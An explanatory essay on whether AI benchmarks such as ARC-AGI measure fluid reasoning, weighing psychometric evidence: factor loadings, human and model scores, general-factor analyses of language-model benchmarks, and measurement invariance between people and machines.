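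Kearns also expresses both kinds of evidence as conditions on the table of loadings. If tests *a* and *b* are supposed to measure an ability and test *d* is not, then *a* and *b* should have positive loadings on the factor for that ability, and *d* should have a lower loading than either. These conditions are a minimum, since loadings of .31, .30 and .29 would meet them but would be weak evidence.

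Researchers usually examine a new test by giving it alongside marker tests, whose loadings are already well established. Suppose they give a new puzzle test with three varied markers of fluid reasoning, which load between .65 and .80 on their factor, and three markers of visual processing. If the new test loads .70 on fluid reasoning and .05 on visual processing, the evidence is both convergent and discriminant. If it loads .40 on each, it is partly a visual test, and a high score could come from either ability. In a bifactor model, the new test might load .70 on *g* and zero on the fluid reasoning group factor, even though the markers load .35 there. It would then correlate well with the reasoning tests, but only through *g*, which also makes it correlate well with the other tests in the battery.

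Even in the best of these cases, a loading of .70 leaves about half of the new test's variance unexplained by fluid reasoning. Some of that half is error. The rest could be skill at one type of puzzle or some other ability that the battery had no markers for, and the loadings cannot show which.

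## The view that a benchmark of unfamiliar rules measures fluid reasoning

ARC-AGI, the best-known AI benchmark described as a test of fluid reasoning, is a collection of visual puzzles, each with its own rule. The software engineer François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) without reporting any factor loadings. He argued from the design of the puzzles that if stored knowledge can't solve them, any person or system that does must be able to reason about new problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains the benchmark, runs competitions on it and makes much the same argument.

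### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet began by criticizing AI researchers for measuring progress by skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a task through built-in knowledge or training data. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

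He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full formula is a weighted average over many tasks, and at its centre is a ratio:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew about the task before it started, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much of a good solution the training examples leave out. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with a generalization difficulty of .6. The first had priors of .1 and experience of .2, and the second had priors of .5 and experience of .3. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 2 for the first system and .75 for the second. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally, but on this task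 the first is more than twice as intelligent by Chollet's measure.

Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. ARC-AGI is designed to hold the denominator constant instead. Everyone gets the same few examples, and the tasks require only "core knowledge", the basic understanding that people are born with or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as counting, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. If all test-takers start with this knowledge, those who solve more tasks from the same examples should be the more efficient learners. The assumption of equal starting knowledge is reasonable for adults but hard to check in an AI system trained on a large part of the internet.

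Chollet also wanted every task to be new, because of what had happened when AI researchers borrowed human intelligence tests. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in such tests. Evans knew what the items looked like and wrote the method for solving them into the program, so the test in effect measured his reasoning. When testing humans, testers can usually assume that people have not practised. To get the same assurance with machines, Chollet requires that the tasks be unknown to both the system and its developers.

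Chollet matched acquired skill to Cattell's crystallized intelligence and the ability to acquire skill to fluid intelligence, and he deliberately left crystallized abilities out of ARC. He concluded that ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". But he thought the CHC list of abilities was too disputed, and perhaps too centred on humans, to use as more than a source of inspiration.

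### A task and its rule

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format shared by the first two versions of the benchmark. A task typically has two to five example pairs, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule turns it into. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The made-up task below is smaller than most real ones. Dots are black cells, G is green and Y is yellow.

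```
Example 1
. G G G .          . G G G .
. G . G .    ->    . G Y G .
. G G G .          . G G G .
. . . . .          . . . . .
```

Example 2
G G G G . .        G G G G . .
G . . G . .        G Y Y G . .
G G G G . .  ->    G G G G . .
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
. . G . G .        . . G . G .
. . G G G .        . . G G G .

Test
. G G G G .
. G . . G .
. G . G G .  ->    ?
. G G G . .
. . . . . G
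. . . G G G
```

Example 1 fits several rules. A black cell might turn yellow if it has green on all four sides, if it has green to its left and right, or if it lies in any space enclosed by green. Example 2 rules out the first because the cells that turn yellow there have green on only three sides. It also rules out the second because the gap in the lower shape has green to its left and right but stays black. Under the third rule, the three black cells inside the upper shape in the test grid turn yellow and nothing else changes.

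Solving an ARC task is induction in the CHC sense, and the task closely resembles a matrix item. However, a matrix test usually offers a choice of answers, whereas an ARC test-taker must build the whole output grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Matrix tests also reuse a small set of rules, while each new ARC task might involve a different idea, such as gravity or counting.

### Three versions

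Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks, like the one above, involve a single transformation, which turned out to be a weakness. In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 per cent of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49 per cent, mostly by brute force, trying enormous numbers of combinations of ready-made operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet and colleagues concede that nearly half of the private tasks may therefore reward computing power rather than efficient reasoning.

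ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format and makes the rules interact. In one task, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the correct position of each object depends on where the previous one went. The designers also treated two tasks as redundant if a single program would probably solve both.

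The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), is a set of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the keys or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time, and thinking does not count as an action.

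The Foundation says the ARC-AGI-3 games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and it calls the combination "agentic intelligence". This is broader than inferring a rule from examples. A player who has to remember what a key did twenty moves ago is also using memory, which CHC counts as a different broad ability. Evidence that ARC-AGI-1 measures fluid reasoning would therefore not automatically apply to ARC-AGI-3.

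### How well people do

The earliest human scores came from two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They scored 97 and 98 per cent and together solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition. Larger samples scored lower. In *Fast and flexible* (2021), a study by New York University researchers, online workers averaged 83.8 per cent on 40 public tasks. The same group's *H-ARC* (2024) covered all 800 public tasks and more than 1,700 people. With three attempts at each task, participants averaged about 76 per cent on the training tasks and 64 per cent on the harder evaluation tasks. Every task but ten was solved by at least one person.

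For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation ran its own study of 407 members of the public, who attended 90-minute sessions in a conference room and were paid at least $115, plus $5 for every task they solved. A candidate task advanced only if at least two people solved some part of it within two attempts, and after further checks every task in the benchmark had at least two solvers. The Foundation bases its statement that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 on this result.

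The average person's score is much lower and harder to estimate. Chollet and colleagues give three figures for the share of attempts that succeeded: 62 per cent over everything they tested, including tasks they later dropped, 66 per cent when they count test grids after selection, and 75 per cent when they aggregate by task. In all three, an attempt is any task that a person looked at for more than five seconds, so someone who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on to an easier one, as the $5 bonus encouraged, was recorded as failing it. The averages therefore probably underestimate what people could do if they persisted.

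The 100 per cent figure describes a group and follows from the rule for selecting tasks. If ten people try a task and two solve it, the task counts as solvable by humans, although the other eight failed. An AI system that solves 80 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 therefore scores above all three averages but well below the panel, and both comparisons are valid. The comparison with the averages seems fairer for a single system, since the panel's score pools the successes of many people.

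The selection rule for ARC-AGI-3 was similar. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished completely on first sight. Many games had six or more finishers.

All these studies show that people can do the tasks without special training, which is what the Foundation needed to know. They can't show which ability the tasks measure, because a solve rate is an average and a factor loading depends on who does well and who does badly. The people who average 66 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 might also average 66 per cent on a vocabulary quiz of suitable difficulty, but that wouldn't show that the quiz measures fluid reasoning. To find out what ARC-AGI-2 measures, one would need to know whether the people who do well on it also do well on syllogisms and number series. A benchmark that everyone could solve completely would be useless for this purpose,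 because everyone would have the same score and there would be no variation to correlate with other tests.

The Foundation found large differences in speed and accuracy within its panel, and faster participants also tended to be more accurate. It compared performance with participants' self-reported characteristics, such as occupation, technical experience, mathematical background and aptitude for puzzles. None was clearly related to the results. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving and not specialised knowledge.

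That is weak discriminant evidence, because self-descriptions are a poor substitute for test scores. The finding also weakens the Foundation's case as well as supporting it. If ARC-AGI-2 measures fluid reasoning, people who consider themselves good at puzzles should do at least slightly better on it, unless people judge their own abilities too poorly for their answers to be useful. In that case, the lack of a correlation with their self-described mathematical background doesn't mean much either.

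### What AI systems score

By late 2026 the best AI systems were scoring close to the maximum on all three versions. The table combines the results on ARC Prize's website with the scores in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition results of 4 December. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning carried over | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
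|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

The last two columns differ in the software around the model. In the standard setup, which the Foundation uses to compare companies on equal terms, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The other setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent in the first setup and 99.9 per cent in the second. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Such a large gap between one model's scores suggests that an ARC-AGI-3 score reflects how much a system can retain as well as how well it reasons.

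When the Foundation released the third version in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent. The best score was about 30 per cent in late July and 99.95 per cent by early September.

Smaller systems that run without internet access are not far behind. Faisal reports that the winning entry in this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry built on an open-source model that scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, both on the public leaderboards.

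ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Ten entries on the Foundation's list have exactly 98.5 per cent. Because these ten scores are identical, they cannot correlate with the same systems' scores on any other test.

### What a pass is supposed to show

Chollet has said that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows only that a system has non-zero fluid intelligence, not that it reasons at a human level. *ARC-AGI-3* also uses the phrase "non-zero fluid intelligence" for the first AI models trained to reason step by step before answering. On this reading, ARC-AGI-1 is a threshold test. The Foundation points out that able people solved over 97 per cent of it with little effort, so it could not measure the upper range of human reasoning.

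The best evidence for the threshold comes from the benchmark's history. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold. The models gained far more knowledge, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 score from any method reached only about 34 per cent. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, one of the new reasoning models, scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with much more computing power. According to the Foundation, no other benchmark at the time showed this change so precisely.

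This is a fairly good argument that ARC-AGI-1 does not simply measure knowledge, since something other than knowledge had to change before the scores rose. It is less clear that the change was in fluid reasoning, because the reasoning models also improved at mathematics and programming, and a general improvement would have raised ARC scores too. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the Foundation infers that fluid reasoning arrived in late 2024 largely from the benchmark whose ability to detect it is in question.

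High scores have also become harder to interpret. A test of fluid reasoning needs problems that are new to the test-taker, and the Foundation believes that leading models have trained, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are no longer truly new to them.

The phrase "non-zero fluid intelligence" also shows how much Chollet's concept differs from the CHC factor. His is an amount that a single system has, with a true zero, and one could in principle measure it even if only one mind existed. Zero on the CHC factor is the group's average, so about half of all people have a negative score, though none of them lack the ability to reason. ARC-AGI might measure one of these well and the other badly.

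### From the design to a loading

A test of fluid reasoning designed from the CHC definition would use unfamiliar problems with hidden rules, require little learned knowledge, and probably resemble ARC-AGI. It is therefore reasonable to expect such a test to load on fluid reasoning in people.

Such expectations are often right, but experienced test-makers have been wrong about their own tests. For example, two Woodcock-Johnson number tests grouped with mathematical knowledge instead of reasoning, where they were expected to group. ARC-AGI scores may also reflect abilities other than reasoning. The puzzles consist entirely of shapes on a grid, so people who are good at visual processing may have an advantage, and the larger ARC-AGI-2 grids give a test-taker a lot to keep in mind. Chollet's phrase "general fluid intelligence" combines two things that CHC separates, the general factor and fluid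 reasoning, which is one of the broad abilities beneath it.

In 2019 Chollet wrote that the makers of an AI test should meet the standards of psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. For validity, they should be able to name the abilities that a good result demonstrates and say how well the test predicts them, preferably with statistics. In a list of the benchmark's weaknesses in the same paper, he conceded that ARC's validity was not established and that assessing it would take large statistical studies of people. He also conceded that he had no measure of how much generalization each task required, which is the numerator of his own ratio.

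The human studies that followed were large, but they were designed to test whether people could solve the tasks and how hard the tasks were. The Foundation still nearly had the data to estimate a loading. Its 407 participants made about 33 attempts each, enough for a rough score per person, and a sample of that size gives reasonably stable correlations. They attempted different selections of tasks, which complicates the analysis but doesn't prevent it. The study lacked marker tests of reasoning, visual processing and vocabulary, which would have taken another hour or so per person.

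## The view that such a benchmark mainly measures one general factor

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, so a few of a model's scores are often enough to predict the rest. A model that is good at mathematics, for example, tends to be good at programming and science questions too. Some researchers conclude that models differ mostly along one dimension, a general factor like the one Spearman inferred from school results. If they are right, ARC-AGI ranks models in roughly the same order as an average of other benchmarks would, and its score adds little information beyond that average, whatever Chollet designed it to measure.

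ARC-AGI could mainly measure one general factor even if nobody can solve its puzzles without reasoning. If the models that reason better also know more and program better, correlations between their scores cannot separate these abilities. A high ARC-AGI score would then mostly indicate that a model is strong in general.

How much a benchmark measures beyond the general factor depends on its loading on that factor. A loading of .90 leaves 19 per cent of the variance for error and any separate reasoning ability. The square root of .19 is .44, so a model's score would still often be nearly half a standard deviation above or below what its general ability predicts.

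### Two early studies

The first large factor analysis of language models found more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was .56. A method that weighs fit against simplicity pointed to three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The reasoning factor correlated .51 with comprehension and .22 with language modelling.

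The factor model fitted badly, with a CFI of .70 and an RMSEA of .26, as one might expect with almost as many tasks as language models. With 29 language models, an observed correlation of .56 is compatible with a true value from about .24 to .77. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found similar groups of tasks.

Their reasoning factor is not clearly fluid reasoning either. Two pattern-matching tasks designed to test fluid reasoning load .74 and .88 on it. But the highest loading is for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions and which the lead researcher had classed as domain knowledge. A task that involves spotting toxic comments loads .83, while questions from a law school entrance test, classed as fluid reasoning, load only .46.

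Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed those that looked like near copies of others. This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of .73, compared with .45 to .50 for human ability tests.

The researchers had planned to fit a CHC hierarchy with a general factor above four broad ones: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge, which is closely related to comprehension-knowledge. When negative variances made that model uninterpretable, they tried one factor and then two, but neither model fitted acceptably. They settled on a bifactor model in which all 12 tests load on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also load on a separate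 factor. To make it fit, they had to allow correlations within three pairs of tests that the factors did not explain.

In this model the general factor explains 65.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in typical human studies. The tests of fluid reasoning have no factor of their own.

Measurement error explains part of the difference between the AI and human correlations. The AI tests were very reliable, partly because some had thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at about .75 to .80 in practice. Correcting the human correlations for error would raise them to roughly .6, closer to .73 but still below it. Among the six shortest AI tests, which had 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was .63.

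### Did the fluid reasoning tests belong together?

Ilić and Gignac's published correlation table allows a simple test of their labels. They chose three tests as measures of fluid reasoning: HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene; GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems; and a selection of elementary mathematics questions. If all three measure fluid reasoning, they should correlate more with one another than with tests of other abilities.

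HellaSwag correlates .45 with the mathematics questions, .58 with GSM8K, and .95 with Winogrande, which was classed as a reading test. In Winogrande, a model chooses which of two things fits the blank in a sentence. Both HellaSwag and Winogrande therefore require a model to judge what makes sense in a short piece of ordinary English, and this shared requirement probably matters more to their correlation than how the tests were classed.

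Averaging the published correlations by ability shows that the problem goes beyond one odd test. Each ability has three tests. Numbers on the diagonal are average correlations between tests of the same ability, and the rest are average correlations between tests of different abilities.

| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative knowledge | Reading and writing | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | .55 | | | |
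| Quantitative knowledge | .58 | .67 | | |
| Reading and writing | .71 | .63 | .91 | |
| Domain knowledge | .74 | .70 | .93 | .98 |

If the labels are right, each number on the diagonal should be higher than the others in its row and column. This is true only for domain knowledge. The fluid reasoning tests do worst. They correlate less with one another than with the tests of any other ability, and they correlate most with tests of knowledge.

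Measurement error does not explain this. The mathematics questions had a reliability of .74. Correcting for measurement error, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, raises HellaSwag's correlations with the other two fluid reasoning tests to .53 and .59, still far below its correlation with Winogrande.

Differences in difficulty are a more serious complication. The median model scored 82 per cent on HellaSwag and 79 per cent on Winogrande, but only 9 per cent on GSM8K. HellaSwag therefore separated the weak models from one another and GSM8K separated the strong ones, and two tests of the same ability can correlate poorly for that reason alone. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless found a similar result for HellaSwag, which loads .88 on their comprehension factor and -.04 on their reasoning factor. They had classed it as domain knowledge,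 a different label from the one the other team of experts gave it.

All this is fairly weak evidence that language models lack a separate fluid reasoning factor, because tests that do not measure fluid reasoning cannot show that it merges with general ability. Ilić and Gignac similarly call their tests of fluid reasoning acceptable at best and note that none used matrices. The table is better evidence against trusting the word "reasoning" in an AI benchmark's description, at least until someone has checked what the benchmark correlates with.

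### One factor in newer models

Later studies with better data also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. The loadings range from .77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions, to .94 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

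*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. The average rank correlation was .79, and the first principal component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance. This confirmation is not fully independent, because both studies took their scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

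Parallel analysis also kept one factor in Zhu's data, but the first factor was so strong that the analysis could hardly have kept a second. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12. The remaining eigenvalues summed to 2.47, and the second would have had to exceed 1.57 to be kept. A modest reasoning factor shared by three or four benchmarks would almost certainly have fallen short of that threshold.

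Correlations between pairs of benchmarks avoid the problem of choosing a number of factors. The research group Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of .73 over all pairs. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, the median was .79 for benchmarks in the same category and .68 for benchmarks in different ones. (One passage of the group's longer analysis swaps the two figures, but its summary agrees with this order.)

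The small drop from .79 to .68 suggests that a benchmark's subject matters much less than a model's general strength. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models correlate highly almost automatically, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything.

### An index with one number per model

Epoch uses these correlations to justify its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number for general capability. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and an S-shaped curve relates capability to the expected score:

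expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(-slope × (capability - difficulty)))

On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of .2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 50 per cent, and one with a capability of 155 should score 88 per cent. With a slope of .1, the second model would score only 73 per cent. Because the curves put all benchmarks on one scale, the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

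The formula allows only one ability, so the index cannot reveal a second. Any other ability would appear as misfit, with some models scoring above the curve on one kind of benchmark and below it on another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, reports a few such specialised models but finds that the single number generally predicts scores well. It also acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model, since one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

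### What a single number leaves out

Zhu tested the claim that a benchmark adds little to a general index. He hid each of four benchmarks of paid professional work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81 per cent. This gain was small but larger than chance would explain, and a similar gain appeared for the eight other benchmarks. It disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods predicted the scores less accurately.

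So the general index leaves out a little information. The result also confirms that a dimension too weak for parallel analysis to retain can still help predict scores.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing individual questions instead of total scores. The researchers used the answers of more than 4,000 AI models to questions from six benchmarks to compare six possible factor structures, testing each on held-out answers. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, a one-factor model rated the right one as more likely to be correct 90 per cent of the time, and a bifactor model did so 95 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that one factor alone is untenable, but that the general factor is strong and does not depend on which questions they sample.

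Hardy and colleagues' results for separate benchmarks bear more directly on reasoning. After they accounted for the general factor, what remained of the scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, was much higher for models trained to follow instructions, so IFEval measures something besides the general factor. They treat BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, as a test of complex reasoning. What remained of its scores, however, had no clear relation to a model's size or to any type of training they examined, and improvement came almost entirely through the general factor.

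This is some of the best evidence for applying the one-factor view to reasoning benchmarks, but it may not extend to ARC-AGI. The 23 tasks are varied, and adding up scores on varied tasks tends to cancel out whatever is particular to each and leave general ability. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use one kind of task throughout, so more of what is particular to that task should remain in the total.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a reasoning group beneath the general factor. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explains 90 per cent of the variance in scores. After that component is removed, competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science at .59, and arithmetic word problems correlate with programming at .53. Seven of the ten residual correlations are negative, which the paper interprets as signs of specialisation.

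The negative correlations are largely a product of the method. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, removing it forces each model's five leftover scores to add up to about zero. A model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must score below it on others, so the average leftover correlation has to be close to -.25, and in the paper it is -.24. The positive correlations are more interesting because the method pushes correlations down, but they are unstable. The leftover correlation between mathematics and science was .92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and .13 among models from the following six months. Each group contained a handful of models.

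Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in a wider set of benchmarks. The first component has positive weights on all the listed benchmarks and captures about half of the variance. Parallel analysis gives borderline support for the second. Models that score high on it tend to do well at tasks that require them to act for themselves, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and to be weak at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

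No broad ability in the CHC model matches that pattern. Claudiness looks more like a result of one company's priorities. Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence that models' abilities rise together because developers work on all of them, rather than because they depend on a single ability. Whether the general factor reflects size, release date or training is a separate question.

The share of variance that studies credit to the general dimension differs a good deal:

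| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | First component |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% | First component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Common factor |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Bifactor model |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 on | About 50% | First component |

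The figures are not strictly comparable, because components include unique variance and Epoch filled gaps in its data with estimates from similar models. But the highest share comes from the smallest set of benchmarks, and the lowest comes from a set that includes video, computer use and a factory-building game. The general factor may look stronger in AI models than in people partly because the models are tested on narrow batteries, nearly all of them in text.

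### Where ARC-AGI falls

Of these analyses, only Epoch's includes ARC-AGI, and Epoch does not list it among the main weights for either component. The one-factor view of ARC-AGI therefore rests mostly on results from other benchmarks.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index ought to help test this view. Epoch AI now calculates it from 264 models' results on 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In an earlier analysis, it reported that individual benchmarks had a median rank correlation of .90 with the index, ranging from .46 to .96, but gave no separate figure for either version of ARC-AGI. At a correlation of .90, the index would account for 81 per cent of the variation in ARC-AGI rankings, compared with only 21 per cent at .46.

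Even a published correlation between ARC-AGI and the index would be somewhat too high, because including ARC-AGI in the index raises the correlation. A fairer test would be to recalculate the index without ARC-AGI and compare models released within a few months of one another.

The sudden rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores when reasoning models arrived does not by itself count against the one-factor view, because Epoch's curve can produce such a jump with a single ability. If a benchmark has a high difficulty and a steep slope, scores stay near zero while capability rises a long way, then climb almost to the top within a short range. Distinguishing this explanation from one with more than one ability would require models with the same general capability and very different ARC-AGI scores.

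Haznitrama and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they gave human-style tests to ten models and compared the results with other benchmarks. They adapted three tests:

- Raven's matrices, in a picture version and a text version that uses strings of characters.
- A spatial memory test, in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. The model can see its earlier moves, so the test is less about remembering than about using the information.
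- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the model matches cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated .86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. This favours the one-factor view, since psychologists devised the original tests for people and for quite different purposes. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .50 to .97.

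Haznitrama and colleagues also compared the memory and card-sorting tests with existing AI tests of similar abilities. The hard text version of the memory test correlated .43 with a test of answering questions about long documents, and the hard text version of the card-sorting test correlated .24 with a test of switching between tasks. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero in a sample this small, so they provide little evidence that either test measures the intended ability in models.

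The picture matrices, by contrast, correlated only .09 with the average of the 11 benchmarks, but .87 with ARC-AGI-2 in the six models that had scores on both. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign of an abstract visual reasoning factor that standard benchmarks often miss. If this pattern held up, it would be almost exactly what supporters of ARC-AGI need, a high correlation with the best-known test of fluid reasoning and a low one with general capability.

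The low correlation may have more to do with visual perception than with reasoning, since a model that cannot make out the shapes will fail however well it reasons. People averaged 81 per cent on the picture matrices, but the best model scored 49 per cent and GPT-5 only 28 per cent. Two models scored 10 per cent, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight answers. GPT-5 did much better on the text matrices, scoring 54 per cent on the multiple-choice version, whereas people found the text harder than the pictures. The models also did not all take the test under the same conditions, because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for two of the ten models after it had been using up their output limits.

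The high correlation with ARC-AGI-2 depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and the other five scored between 5 and 10 per cent. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation calculated from the published scores falls to about .65. With only five models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

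## The view that human ability factors do not carry over to AI systems

A factor loading describes how a test works in the group that took it. A loading estimated among adults uses no data from AI systems, whose scores might differ for other reasons, such as how many similar puzzles their developers used in training. Some researchers therefore hold that a loading found in people is not by itself evidence of what the test measures in an AI system. On this view, even if ARC-AGI-2 loaded .90 on fluid reasoning in people, researchers would still need separate evidence to call a model's score a measure of fluid reasoning.

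This problem also occurs in tests of people. Arithmetic word problems in English mainly measure arithmetic skill in native speakers, but in recent immigrants they also measure English reading ability.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to an ability in the same way in two groups, so that equal scores mean equal ability. Psychologists check this with a version of the factor model that includes an intercept, the score to expect when ability is zero:

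score = intercept + loading × ability + error

When researchers standardize scores within one group, the intercept is zero, so they can leave it out. To compare two groups, they need the original scores. The loading then becomes a slope, the number of points each unit of ability adds.

Suppose scores on a puzzle test have an intercept of 20 and a slope of 10 on reasoning ability in people, but an intercept of 60 and a slope of 2 in machines. Ignoring measurement error, a person who scores 80 has an ability of (80 - 20)/10 = 6, while a machine with the same score has an ability of (80 - 60)/2 = 10. At a score of 64, the person's ability is 4.4 and the machine's is 2. Treating equal scores as equal abilities would therefore underrate the machine at 80 and overrate it at 64. The machines' intercept and slope might arise if their developers had trained them on many similar puzzles. The machines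 could then solve most of the items with stored methods, however well they reasoned, and their reasoning ability would affect only the rest.

The formal definition, which Meredith published in 1993, is stricter. At any given level of ability, the whole distribution of scores must be the same in both groups. In practice, researchers test weaker conditions in order:

| Level of invariance | What must match in the two groups | What it allows |
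|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests load on which factors | Looking for the same factors in both groups |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing gaps: ten points means the same difference in ability in either group |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts as well | Comparing a machine's level of ability with a person's |

If the slope in the example were 10 in both groups and the intercepts stayed at 20 and 60, the test would have metric invariance but not scalar invariance. A ten-point difference would mean one unit of ability in either group, but a score of 80 would mean an ability of 6 in a person and 2 in a machine. A claim that an AI system has reached the human level of fluid reasoning needs scalar invariance. A claim that ARC-AGI ranks AI systems by their fluid reasoning does not, because it doesn't compare them with people, but it still needs evidence from AI systems.

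### Differences between people and processes within one

A factor summarizes differences within a group, so it need not describe how any one member works. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors because they have had more practice, yet any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. Someone who knew only the correlation across typists would wrongly expect a typist to make fewer errors by speeding up.

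Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance...*, looked for the same discrepancy in mental tests. They gave 101 young adults nine tasks of perceptual speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days each, then calculated correlations across people and, for each person separately, across days. The correlations across days differed greatly from person to person and from those of the group. Perceptual speed loaded .27 on the general factor across people, but -.06 on average across one person's days once gradual improvement from practice was removed. For almost all the tasks, the group's correlations predicted a person's daily ups and downs no better than that person's own average did.

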